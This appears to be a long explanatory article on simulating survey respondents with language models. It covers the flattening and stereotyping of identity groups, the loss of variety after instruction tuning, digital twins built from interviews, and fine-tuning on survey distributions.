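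The real gap between two groups may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in a simulated poll.

### Combining simulations with real polls

The website 50+1 collects and averages polls but excludes simulated ones because their errors are likely to be highly correlated with one another. Averaging works because different polls make partly different mistakes. Simulated polls that are less accurate than human polls might still improve an average if their errors differed enough.

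The effect of correlated errors is easy to calculate. If *n* polls each have a typical error of σ, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Suppose ten polls each have a typical error of 6 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, averaging them reduces the error to about 3.2 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the error is still 5.7 points, and adding a hundred more polls would barely reduce it. These correlations are invented, but simulated polls from different companies could easily resemble the second case if the companies use the same few models and similar census data.

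In the 2026 Senate races, simulated forecasts leaned 5.7 points too Republican and polling averages leaned 3.8 points too Republican. Giving the two equal weight would have produced a lean of about 4.8 points, worse than using the polls alone. Adding simulations could improve a polling average if they tended to err in the opposite direction from the polls.

### Who ran the tests

Neither Verasight nor Pew is a neutral judge of simulated polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents are no substitute. Pew conducts its own surveys and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. The Senate test is less open to suspicion of bias than most, because Verasight published its procedure, fixed the forecasts in advance and scored them against election returns it did not control.

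A company that sells simulations could fairly object that Verasight tested imitations of common industry methods and that its own product is better. It could support this claim by publishing dated forecasts for many races or surveys before the results exist, then reporting how every forecast turned out. A few successes chosen afterwards would be much weaker evidence, since a company that makes enough forecasts will get some right by luck. Surveys would be especially useful for this test because they allow hundreds of comparisons a year on subjects where party alone does not predict the answer.

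## Why simulated groups come out too uniform or stereotyped

Pew's simulated respondents sometimes agreed almost unanimously where real members of the same group were divided. Researchers call this loss of variety within a group flattening. A simulation can also misrepresent a group by giving its members stereotyped answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for both problems in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, comparing simulated members of a group with real members and with outsiders who were trying to answer as members.

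### Members, outsiders and models

The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, about 100 members answered questions as themselves, and about 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The team also gave the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and told them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

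Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others were about political views on subjects that divide the groups, or whether a message was offensive.

The team deleted phrases such as "Black person" from the answers so that they could not match on the label alone. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found the most similar answer from a member and from an outsider. The team also used five other measures of similarity. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on the first question, and 48 across the two political questions. The table counts the comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders.

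| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political views (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

Simulated women and members of Generation Z also resembled outsiders' imitations in just over half of the political comparisons. The effect did not appear when people and models judged offensive messages, because identity made little difference to those answers. The six measures all use the same answers, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. On the first question, only the three identities in the table showed the effect consistently.

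GPT-4 produced such an imitation when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision. Its answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A real person with impaired vision would probably talk about immigration itself rather than their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training text. Writers rarely state their race or disabilities, so a blind person's post about immigration usually doesn't show that the writer is blind. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted writers. A persona prompt that names the identity therefore steers the model towards what others have written about the group.

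This would also explain why the table includes white people along with two minorities. White Americans tend to treat being white as the norm and rarely mention it, so the people who do mention it are often not white. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

The team did not trace any answer to its training text, but an experiment with names supports the explanation. Names often appear beside text that their owners wrote. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man", the answers for Black men and women were usually closer to those of real members, though a gap remained. Exceptions included Black men on one of the smaller models, and names helped less for white people. Names also can't convey most disabilities.

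Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and nearly every measure. When the team sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Simulated non-binary people repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The real respondents were less uniform, and one used both "he" and "they". Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) studied a related bias in how much variety models show within different social groups, and compared it to one that psychologists have observed in people.

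The team tried to restore variety by raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose words more randomly. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, but its answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones.

### Why call it a harm

Wang and colleagues argue that when simulations misrepresent marginalized groups, the errors are also a harm because of how outsiders have spoken for these groups in the past. For example, researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A simulation that draws on outsiders' accounts could misrepresent a group in the same way while appearing to consult it.

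They also object that persona prompts naming an identity can present it as a fixed nature that determines how someone talks. GPT-4 produced greetings such as "Hey girl!" when speaking as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a white man. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* likewise lists essentializing identities among its six errors. Identity labels are often unnecessary, for example when a designer only wants a wide range of reactions to a product. Personas made of random everyday details (a cat named George, a favourite meal of chicken and rice) gave at least as wide a range as personas based on race or gender.

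*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues) distinguishes scientific invalidity from epistemic injustice, which it defines as systematically misrepresenting certain groups as sources of knowledge. Better models could reduce both. But some of the objection to simulating a group would remain even if the simulation were perfect, because the group would still have had no say in a study about it.

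One could reply that many surveys leave small groups out anyway, and that a good simulation might serve these groups better than omitting them. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would allow simulations in pilot studies, when a human study would be too expensive, or when the material might distress participants. The argument is weaker for groups that researchers rarely reach, because there are few human answers to check the simulation against.

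### Where the variety is lost

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to how models are trained to predict text. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. They argue that training this way favors the likeliest output and so removes variety.

The arithmetic does not support this as a complete explanation. Suppose that 60% of the relevant texts continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average penalty of

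L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Suppose 60% of a group gives one answer, 40% gives another, and a model assigns probability q to the majority answer. The model's expected prediction loss, −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at q = 0.99. Training on prediction alone therefore teaches a model to keep the minority answer at its true frequency, at least if the model has enough text to learn from. The four models in the study had all been trained further to follow instructions, so the experiment could not show which stage of training removed the variety.

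Jang and colleagues compared the stages directly. They told models what distribution to draw from, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and called each model 200 times. The table gives the average total variation distance between the requested and actual distributions over five tasks.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.45 |
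| Qwen 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were far from perfect, but the training that turns a model into an assistant made every family worse. OLMo 2's developers released a copy after each stage of this training, and the distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training of the original kind did no damage. A version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra words and lines of code scored 0.17. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) also found less diversity after assistant training.

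One likely reason is that this training rewards a model most for giving the highest-scoring answer every time, even to a question on which people disagree. But rewards can't be the only cause, because the Mistral model had reportedly learned only by imitating examples. The comparison covers only small models, since few developers release matching base and tuned versions of large ones.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

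Much of the lost variety can be recovered. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw from the 70/30 distribution, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the percentages or list 20 sample draws, it got the proportions almost exactly right. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for separate draws and 0.03 for descriptions.

In another task, GPT-4o was supposed to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4. It chose 1 every time. Each answer was allowed on its own, but together they did not have the required even split.

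Raising the temperature looks like the natural repair, and a short calculation shows why it fails. A model gives each option a score before choosing. If the scores of A and B differ by g, the odds of A over B at temperature T are

odds = exp(g / T).

In the 70/30 task, the log-probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at the ordinary temperature of 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 draws. On 13 real survey questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the distance from the human answers only from 0.48 to 0.46.

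Step-by-step reasoning fails for a different reason. The team told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed the instructions, but its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. In some harder tasks, its answer didn't match the number it had generated. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 forbidden, it returned 37 about half the time.

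A researcher can have the model write the percentages and let an ordinary computer program make the draws, since it can generate random numbers properly. For studies that need an answer from the model itself for each persona, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona between calls. This reduced the distance between the simulated and human answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans also matched the real ones more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The method relies on the model's sensitivity to wording, so the variety it adds may not have the same causes as the differences between people.

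Five other, newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed the requested distribution by a wide margin in 21 of 25 tests, but the severity varied a good deal. When asked for a random number, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most frequent number, 73, came up only 11% of the time. In one run of the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 chose A in 77% of calls. A researcher can easily test a model for this fault by repeating one prompt.

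### What happens to the percentages

If every simulated member gives the model's most likely answer, the group looks unanimous even when the model's probabilities are accurate. For example, if 60% of the real group would say yes and the model gives yes a 60% probability, the simulated poll still shows 100% yes.

The method of collecting a model's answers can change the size of the gap between two simulated groups. Suppose all churchgoers say yes to a question and everyone else says no. Churchgoers make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the real gap is 20 percentage points. The persona prompts don't mention church, but the model has picked up some of the difference and puts the chance of a yes at 55% for group A and 45% for group B. Sampling many answers from these probabilities gives a gap of about 10 points. Always taking the more likely answer gives a gap of 100 points, because every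 simulated member of group A says yes and every simulated member of group B says no.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Simulation, averaging probabilities | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Simulation, likeliest answer from each persona | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

With the same estimates, the same model halves the gap between groups under one method and multiplies it by five under the other. Simulated groups come out too similar when the prompt leaves out a trait that matters and the model also underestimates how much the groups differ in it. Leaving out the trait is not enough on its own, because if the model's estimates of how many people in each group go to church were accurate, averaging would still give the correct figures of 60% and 40%.

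The difference in method could explain the opposite errors of Pew and Verasight, though this is only a candidate explanation. If so, single answers should exaggerate differences between groups on questions where their majorities disagree, and erase differences where the majorities agree. For example, if 80% of one group and 60% of another would say yes, the most likely answer is yes for both, so both come out at 100% and the gap disappears. Applying both methods to the same model, personas and questions would test this.

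The closest existing test, from Turkey, is *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026), which used World Values Survey data and three models from different developers. When the models gave one answer per persona, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.40 to 0.56 times the human figure. When the same models described the whole distribution, it was 1.26 to 1.37 times the human figure, so changing the method turned too little variety into too much. This supports the explanation, but it concerns variety in the whole population and doesn't test the part about gaps between groups.

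Özkan also varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 and found no effect on the spread of single answers. Temperature mostly changes how much one persona's answer varies from call to call, while the missing variety was between personas.

### Party labels as stereotypes

A model can also start with a wrong picture of the group, and party labels seem to encourage this. In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave a wide range of models the profiles of real respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. Each model predicted every person's position on 30 policy questions, on subjects from abortion to tariffs. The best got 72% of individual answers right, making about a third fewer errors than always guessing the more popular side would.

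Shor and colleagues found that the models' predictions depended heavily on party. They found much less evidence that the models used other traits accurately. For every model, the typical error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. Most models also placed the parties too far apart on a left–right scale calculated from all the answers, and GPT-5 mini nearly doubled the distance.

| Group | Real respondents | Average error | Questions with the majority on the right side |
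|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10 points | 24 of 30 |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 18 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 15 of 30 |

The average errors don't support the draft's use of Black Republicans to show that models do much worse on rare groups, because the error for white Republicans was slightly larger. The last column is better evidence, because GPT-3.5 did no better than chance at identifying the majority side for Black Republicans. That result is still uncertain, since percentages from 121 people can be off by about nine points either way, which is enough to reverse some close majorities.

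If 70% of real Republicans oppose a policy but all the simulated ones do, the 30-point error could have either of two causes. The model may estimate that nearly all Republicans oppose the policy, or it may correctly estimate 70% but give the most likely answer every time. Researchers can distinguish between these by asking the model for the percentage. In tests by Jang and colleagues, asking GPT-4o for percentages halved its error, but its answers still differed substantially from the human ones, so both causes probably play a part.

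The predictions were also unstable. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 different orders. Predicted support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Whether a prompt lists someone's age or party first has no bearing on their views, so a pollster who used a single order could have reported any figure in that range.

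### People who resemble nobody

Even if every percentage were right, simulated people might still hold combinations of views that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko's first measure showed that many humans have no close match among the simulated people. They also measured the distance in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest human. On this measure too, a fresh human sample scores about 1.

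Together, the two measures distinguish two kinds of failure. In contraction, simulated people stay close to typical humans, so people with unusual views have no simulated counterpart. In the pattern Kumagae and Kaneko call off-support, simulated people give sets of answers unlike any human's. On the 2024 American National Election Studies, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and a small Gemini model scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on the second measure, a sign of contraction. GPT-5.4-nano and two open models scored between 1.14 and 1.21, which puts them off-support. Kumagae and Kaneko link contraction to flattening, and off-support answers to the misportrayal that Wang and colleagues described.

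Trying to fix one failure can worsen the other. Raising the temperature barely changed how well the simulation covered real people, but it made the simulated people less like any real person. Having the two tested models reason more before each answer pushed them towards contraction.

Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers until each question's percentages matched the human ones within every group, but this only partly helped. On the World Values Survey, the coverage scores fell from 1.20–1.28 to 1.13–1.15, so more than half of the excess over 1 remained. Simulating more people was a very inefficient way to lower the scores. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 humans, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, and judging by the trend, reaching 1 would take at least 500,000.

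A check on correlations can miss the problem if it compares only how group averages rise and fall together across questions. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members turns the individuals into random mixtures, but leaves the group averages, and therefore the score, unchanged. A generator that drew every answer independently scored 0.994 on this test, when the highest score to expect from real people was 0.995. The remedy of letting a computer program make the draws can likewise restore the variety in each answer without restoring the links between answers, if the program treats each question separately.

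Models also lose the structure of cultural tastes. When models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answer an American survey of arts participation as simulated respondents, those respondents like too many things. The models badly distort how tastes relate to one another and to people's backgrounds. They caricature differences by race and gender, and some links they make between taste and class are out of date.

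### Singapore and Turkey

Most tests use American surveys, and models are trained on a great deal of text about American opinion. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4 on Singapore, a multilingual city-state with a Chinese majority. They described 2,012 World Values Survey respondents by 14 traits, such as religion, home language and parents' education, and generated 30 simulated versions of each person. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as theft or divorce are ever justifiable.

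The simulated averages were moderately accurate, about 0.4 human standard deviations off. But the simulated answers varied less than the human answers on every question, and kept only 24% of the human spread on average. A few of the moral questions, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), show how uneven the errors were.

| Is it justifiable? | Human average | Simulated average | Human spread (SD) | Simulated spread (SD) |
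|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Death penalty | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Divorce | 4.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Homosexuality | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

All 60,360 simulated answers on benefits fraud were "never justifiable", and six other moral questions had the same unanimous result. Answers about homosexuality kept far more of their variety than those on any other subject. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to treat homosexuality as Singapore's one live moral dispute. If so, simulated answers stay varied only where the training text contains open argument. Few people publish defences of benefits fraud, though some will tell an interviewer that it is occasionally justifiable, so the simulation would miss their disagreement.

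The simulations also reproduced the relations between answers poorly. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, then correlated the simulated figures with the human ones. When they asked the questions in small blocks, the correlation was 0.28 for immigration and 0.57 for moral questions, compared with nearly 1 for a resample of the real respondents. Putting the whole questionnaire into a single prompt raised the correlations to 0.42 and 0.69 and halved the cost. Both were still well below the resample's, so splitting the questions across separate calls explains only part of the problem.

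The study had no American comparison, so it does not show that GPT-5.4 simulates Singaporeans worse than Americans. It does cite earlier work in which simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. National averages would hide these differences, as they do in the United States.

In Turkey, Özkan built personas from the demographic details and values of 2,414 survey respondents. In each of 20 runs, 40 of these personas reacted to one of four invented scenarios. The most popular option took 69% of the personas' choices on average, but only 36% when the same model described the whole population's reactions. No human answers exist for these scenarios, so the comparison can't show which method is closer to the truth.

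In a past national election, the largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but the simulated voters gave it 88.0%. When asked directly for the national result, the model came very close, probably because it had read the figure. In a separate test on survey questions, playing a longer persona with a backstory made the answers less accurate and more uniform.

Özkan attributes the election failure to information missing from the personas. Supporters of two ideologically distinct parties gave nearly the same answers to the survey's values questions. They differed in identity and in their feelings about the candidates, but the survey had not asked about either.

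## Simulating particular people from interviews and past answers

Özkan blamed the failed Turkish election simulation on facts missing from the personas. An obvious remedy is to tell the model much more about each person. A researcher can interview a 70-year-old widow in Georgia rather than just describe one, then give the model the transcript and ask it to answer as she would. To simulate a group, researchers build such a "digital twin" of each member of a sample and tabulate the twins' answers.

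In principle, estimating a group's percentages doesn't require simulating particular people. A model that accurately represented how opinions were spread among elderly widows could give the figures without information about any one of them. But models often misrepresent groups, partly because they were trained on what outsiders wrote about them. An interview provides a member's own account, along with facts that differ between people with the same traits, which could restore some of the variety that simulated groups lack.

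### A thousand two-hour interviews

Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, ran the best-known test of this idea. They released it in 2024 and have since repeated it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. It followed the script of the American Voices Project, an existing interview study that asks people about their life story and experiences such as arrest, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS) and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

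To simulate each person, the team put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt with an instruction to imitate the person and up to four questions to answer. The model got no further training. For comparison, the team also built simulations from demographic traits, from a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, from their other survey answers, and from the interview and survey answers together. To keep the model from copying answers, the team removed the target questions from the survey answers and dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview script, leaving 150.

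The 2024 version became known for a score of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy relative to people's own consistency on retest, not the share of answers they got right. The table gives the same measure for the newer results. Its last column places each method on a scale from 0% (always guessing the most common answer) to 100% (matching people's own consistency).

| Source of the answer | Correct GSS answers | Divided by people's consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
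|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about individuals therefore scores 75% on the scale that produced the well-known 85%. The last column better shows what the interview adds, and the result is still good. Demographic traits were almost useless for telling people apart, while the interview got halfway to matching people's own consistency. That consistency isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy, though. Someone who gives the same yes/no answer on 90% of occasions will agree with their own earlier answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always chose their usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

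Most of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the model relied mainly on facts, not on the way people talked. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

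Answers simulated from interviews and surveys also varied more than those simulated from demographic prompts. Their spread was 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for demographic prompts. The average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the human figure of 0.12. In the five experiments, the typical simulated effect was still 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times for demographic prompts. A researcher who planned a study around such an estimate would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

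Prompting the model with both interviews and surveys, instead of demographics, made its accuracy more even between some groups. The gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, and the gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. Those ideological groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. Interviews alone did not significantly narrow the ideological gap, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 points, to 3.6.

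The simulations failed most clearly in the economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and the most detailed simulations missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for every player would have missed by 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. The simulated players leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, simulations of particular people should be more reliable for opinions than for buying, donating or taking medicine.

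### The same idea on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a much less favourable test. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, mostly from psychological tests. Twins built from these data had earlier predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own, but nobody had compared the twins with simpler personas. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

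They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Near misses score high on this measure, so even random answers do fairly well.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
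| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of extra answers made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy. They helped it rank people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The model's average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten people.

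Twins can get better at ranking people without predicting anyone's answer more closely. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Someone choosing whom to approach with a message may need only that order.

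Part of the contrast with the Stanford results comes from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues compared people with one another on each question. The earlier Stanford study compared questions with one another for each person, which makes a high correlation easier to get because a model can learn which statements are generally popular and score well for everyone. This can make simulations look more accurate than they are. On the personality test, for example, demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 with people's five trait scores, but their average error was no smaller than that from giving everyone the sample's average traits.

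The twins' answers in the mega-study were closer to those of a persona given no information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were also more accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people. Their answers expressed more trust in others and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did, and they correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong. They did not show the default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a classic version, probably because the model had learned the published result in training.

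Newer models did not solve the problem. The team tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among others, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23. How closely the data relate to the questions seems to matter more than the choice of model. The Stanford interviews covered family, work, religion and politics, which the GSS also covers. A personality test has much less bearing on whether someone would share a particular news article. Pew's twins, built from profile information, also estimated public opinion poorly.

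### Predicting some answers from others

Ku and colleagues tested three open models on a survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 election. They gave the models five demographic traits and 28 relevant answers from each respondent, and the models predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The team also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, on the same information from about 960 respondents, together with their answers to the 14 target questions.

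The best language model got 52.1% right, compared with 58.3% for the random forest and 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A statistical model with demographic traits alone got 47.0%, so nearly all the useful information was in the 28 answers. The language models had no training examples from Taiwan's survey, but their prompts included the overall distribution of answers, which a researcher asking a new question would not know. Every target question also had a related question among the 28.

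Accuracy varied much more by topic than by model. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, 44% on the economic outlook, and 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Party loyalty almost determines people's answers to the welfare question. The Taiwan question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest got 56% on it. That score suggests that many people chose the same few points on the scale, a pattern the language models did not reproduce even with the distribution in the prompt.

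When a pollster already has a thousand answers to a question, conventional statistics may work as well as the twins or better. In the American study, decision trees trained on other participants' answers predicted 72.6% of GSS answers correctly, practically the same as the twins built from interviews and surveys. Unlike the decision trees, the twins can attempt a question that nobody has yet answered.

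### Which facts are worth adding

If relevance matters more than quantity, a few well-chosen facts might provide most of the benefit. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, using four German and American surveys and six models. Each persona had five attributes, which could include opinions and habits as well as demographic traits. The team chose the attributes in several ways and compared the totals from the simulated answers with those from the human answers.

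Half the target questions were ones on which people largely agreed, and half were ones that divided them. For questions whose answers have no natural order, the team measured disagreement by normalized entropy:

H = −(Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ n,

where pₖ is the share choosing option k and n is the number of options. A yes/no question that splits people 50–50 scores 1, and one that splits them 90–10 scores 0.47.

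Personas worked better on divisive questions than on those where nearly everyone agrees. Without personas the pattern reversed, because a model's default answer is often the majority's. The simplest way to choose the five attributes, taking those most strongly correlated with the target question in the survey data, also worked best. Asking the model to choose them worked less well, and its choices changed from run to run. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using data on the same or a similar question, though there may be none for a truly new question.

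Companies often have records of what people buy or watch. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write personas from shopping histories, film reviews and answers to unrelated surveys. The model also guessed each person's demographic traits so the team could assign the personas to groups. Thirty personas per group gave percentages for each question, and the team averaged them.

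These personas rarely beat a prompt that stated a single trait, such as "You are Male". On the GSS, the total variation distance from the human answers was 0.151 with the single trait, 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews. The film reviews did no better than giving the model no information about the group. This was partly because the model often guessed people's traits wrongly and put their personas in the wrong group. Using the true traits to assign personas reduced the error for every survey source.

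Personas built from the GSS itself did better when the model had people's true traits and at least 40% of the survey's questions. In three tests with 80% of the questions, the average distance was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for the single-trait prompt. The improvement was largest for small groups, but Lee and colleagues did not test groups defined by combinations of traits, such as older Black women.

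That is a small gain for so much data, and much smaller than in the Stanford study, where adding interviews and surveys roughly halved the error in the distribution of answers. But the Stanford simulations gave a single answer per person, whereas even the simplest prompts in the persona study asked for percentages. Asking for percentages already recovers some of the variety that single answers lose, so richer data may have less left to improve. The case for simulating a group one member at a time is therefore stronger for predicting individuals, and for keeping their answers consistent with one another, than for estimating what share of a group holds an opinion.

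### Twins as a business

Park founded Simile with Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, two of his co-authors on the Stanford study. The company sells simulations of consumers, which clients survey to test products and see how a brand comes across. Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). It hopes eventually to model all eight billion people on earth. Its clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. In autumn 2025 the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. CVS also has a financial interest in Simile, because its venture arm joined the July funding round, according to 中财网's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026).

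Simile claims an accuracy of 85–99%. In light of the Stanford study, a buyer should ask what this figure is a percentage of, which questions it covers, and how well demographic personas would have done on them. The study is the main published evidence for the approach, but it does not validate the product. Its participants' data may be used only for academic research, so commercial twins must be built from other data. Paying 400,000 people the $60 that each Stanford participant received would cost $24 million, so CVS's twins were probably each built from much less than a two-hour interview. The games also give some reason to doubt that even a good interview can accurately predict behaviour, such as whether people take their medicine.

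Building a twin requires personal data, so consent is part of the method. The Stanford participants gave informed consent, and the team has not released the interviews or the twins made from them. But after someone consents to an interview, their twin can go on answering questions that they never heard and might have refused to answer. Leaving a subject out of the interview does not keep it private, because the model infers many answers from unrelated remarks. Park has acknowledged that the work might raise reasonable concerns about deepfake videos and the use of people's likenesses, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*.

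Protecting participants also makes the results harder to check. Peng and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot fully evaluate the Stanford twins without the interviews. Their own dataset is public, but they withhold the identifiers needed to contact participants, so no one else can ask the same people new questions and compare their answers with the twins'. Lee and colleagues released their code but not the personas linked to individual records, because these could be used to identify people.

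## Training on survey data and correcting with human answers

Richer personas give a model more information about people without changing the model. Researchers who have real survey answers can use them in two other ways. They can train the model further so that its simulated answers come closer to human ones, or they can leave the model alone and correct the estimates calculated from its answers, which is called rectification. Training can help with questions that nobody has asked yet, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Rectification removes the model's average error, whatever its cause, but it needs some human answers to the question being studied.

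### Training on the answers of groups

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a fine-tuning dataset called SubPOP, described in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Each example contains a survey question, a description of a group, and the share of that group who gave each answer. One question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man, and one group is people living in the South.

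The model reads the question and the group, and assigns a probability to each option letter. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the share of real people choosing option k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match. As with the cross-entropy penalty in ordinary training, a model does badly if it puts nearly all its probability on the majority answer of a divided group, so this training works directly against flattening. When the team trained a model on only the most popular answer in each group, it did much worse.

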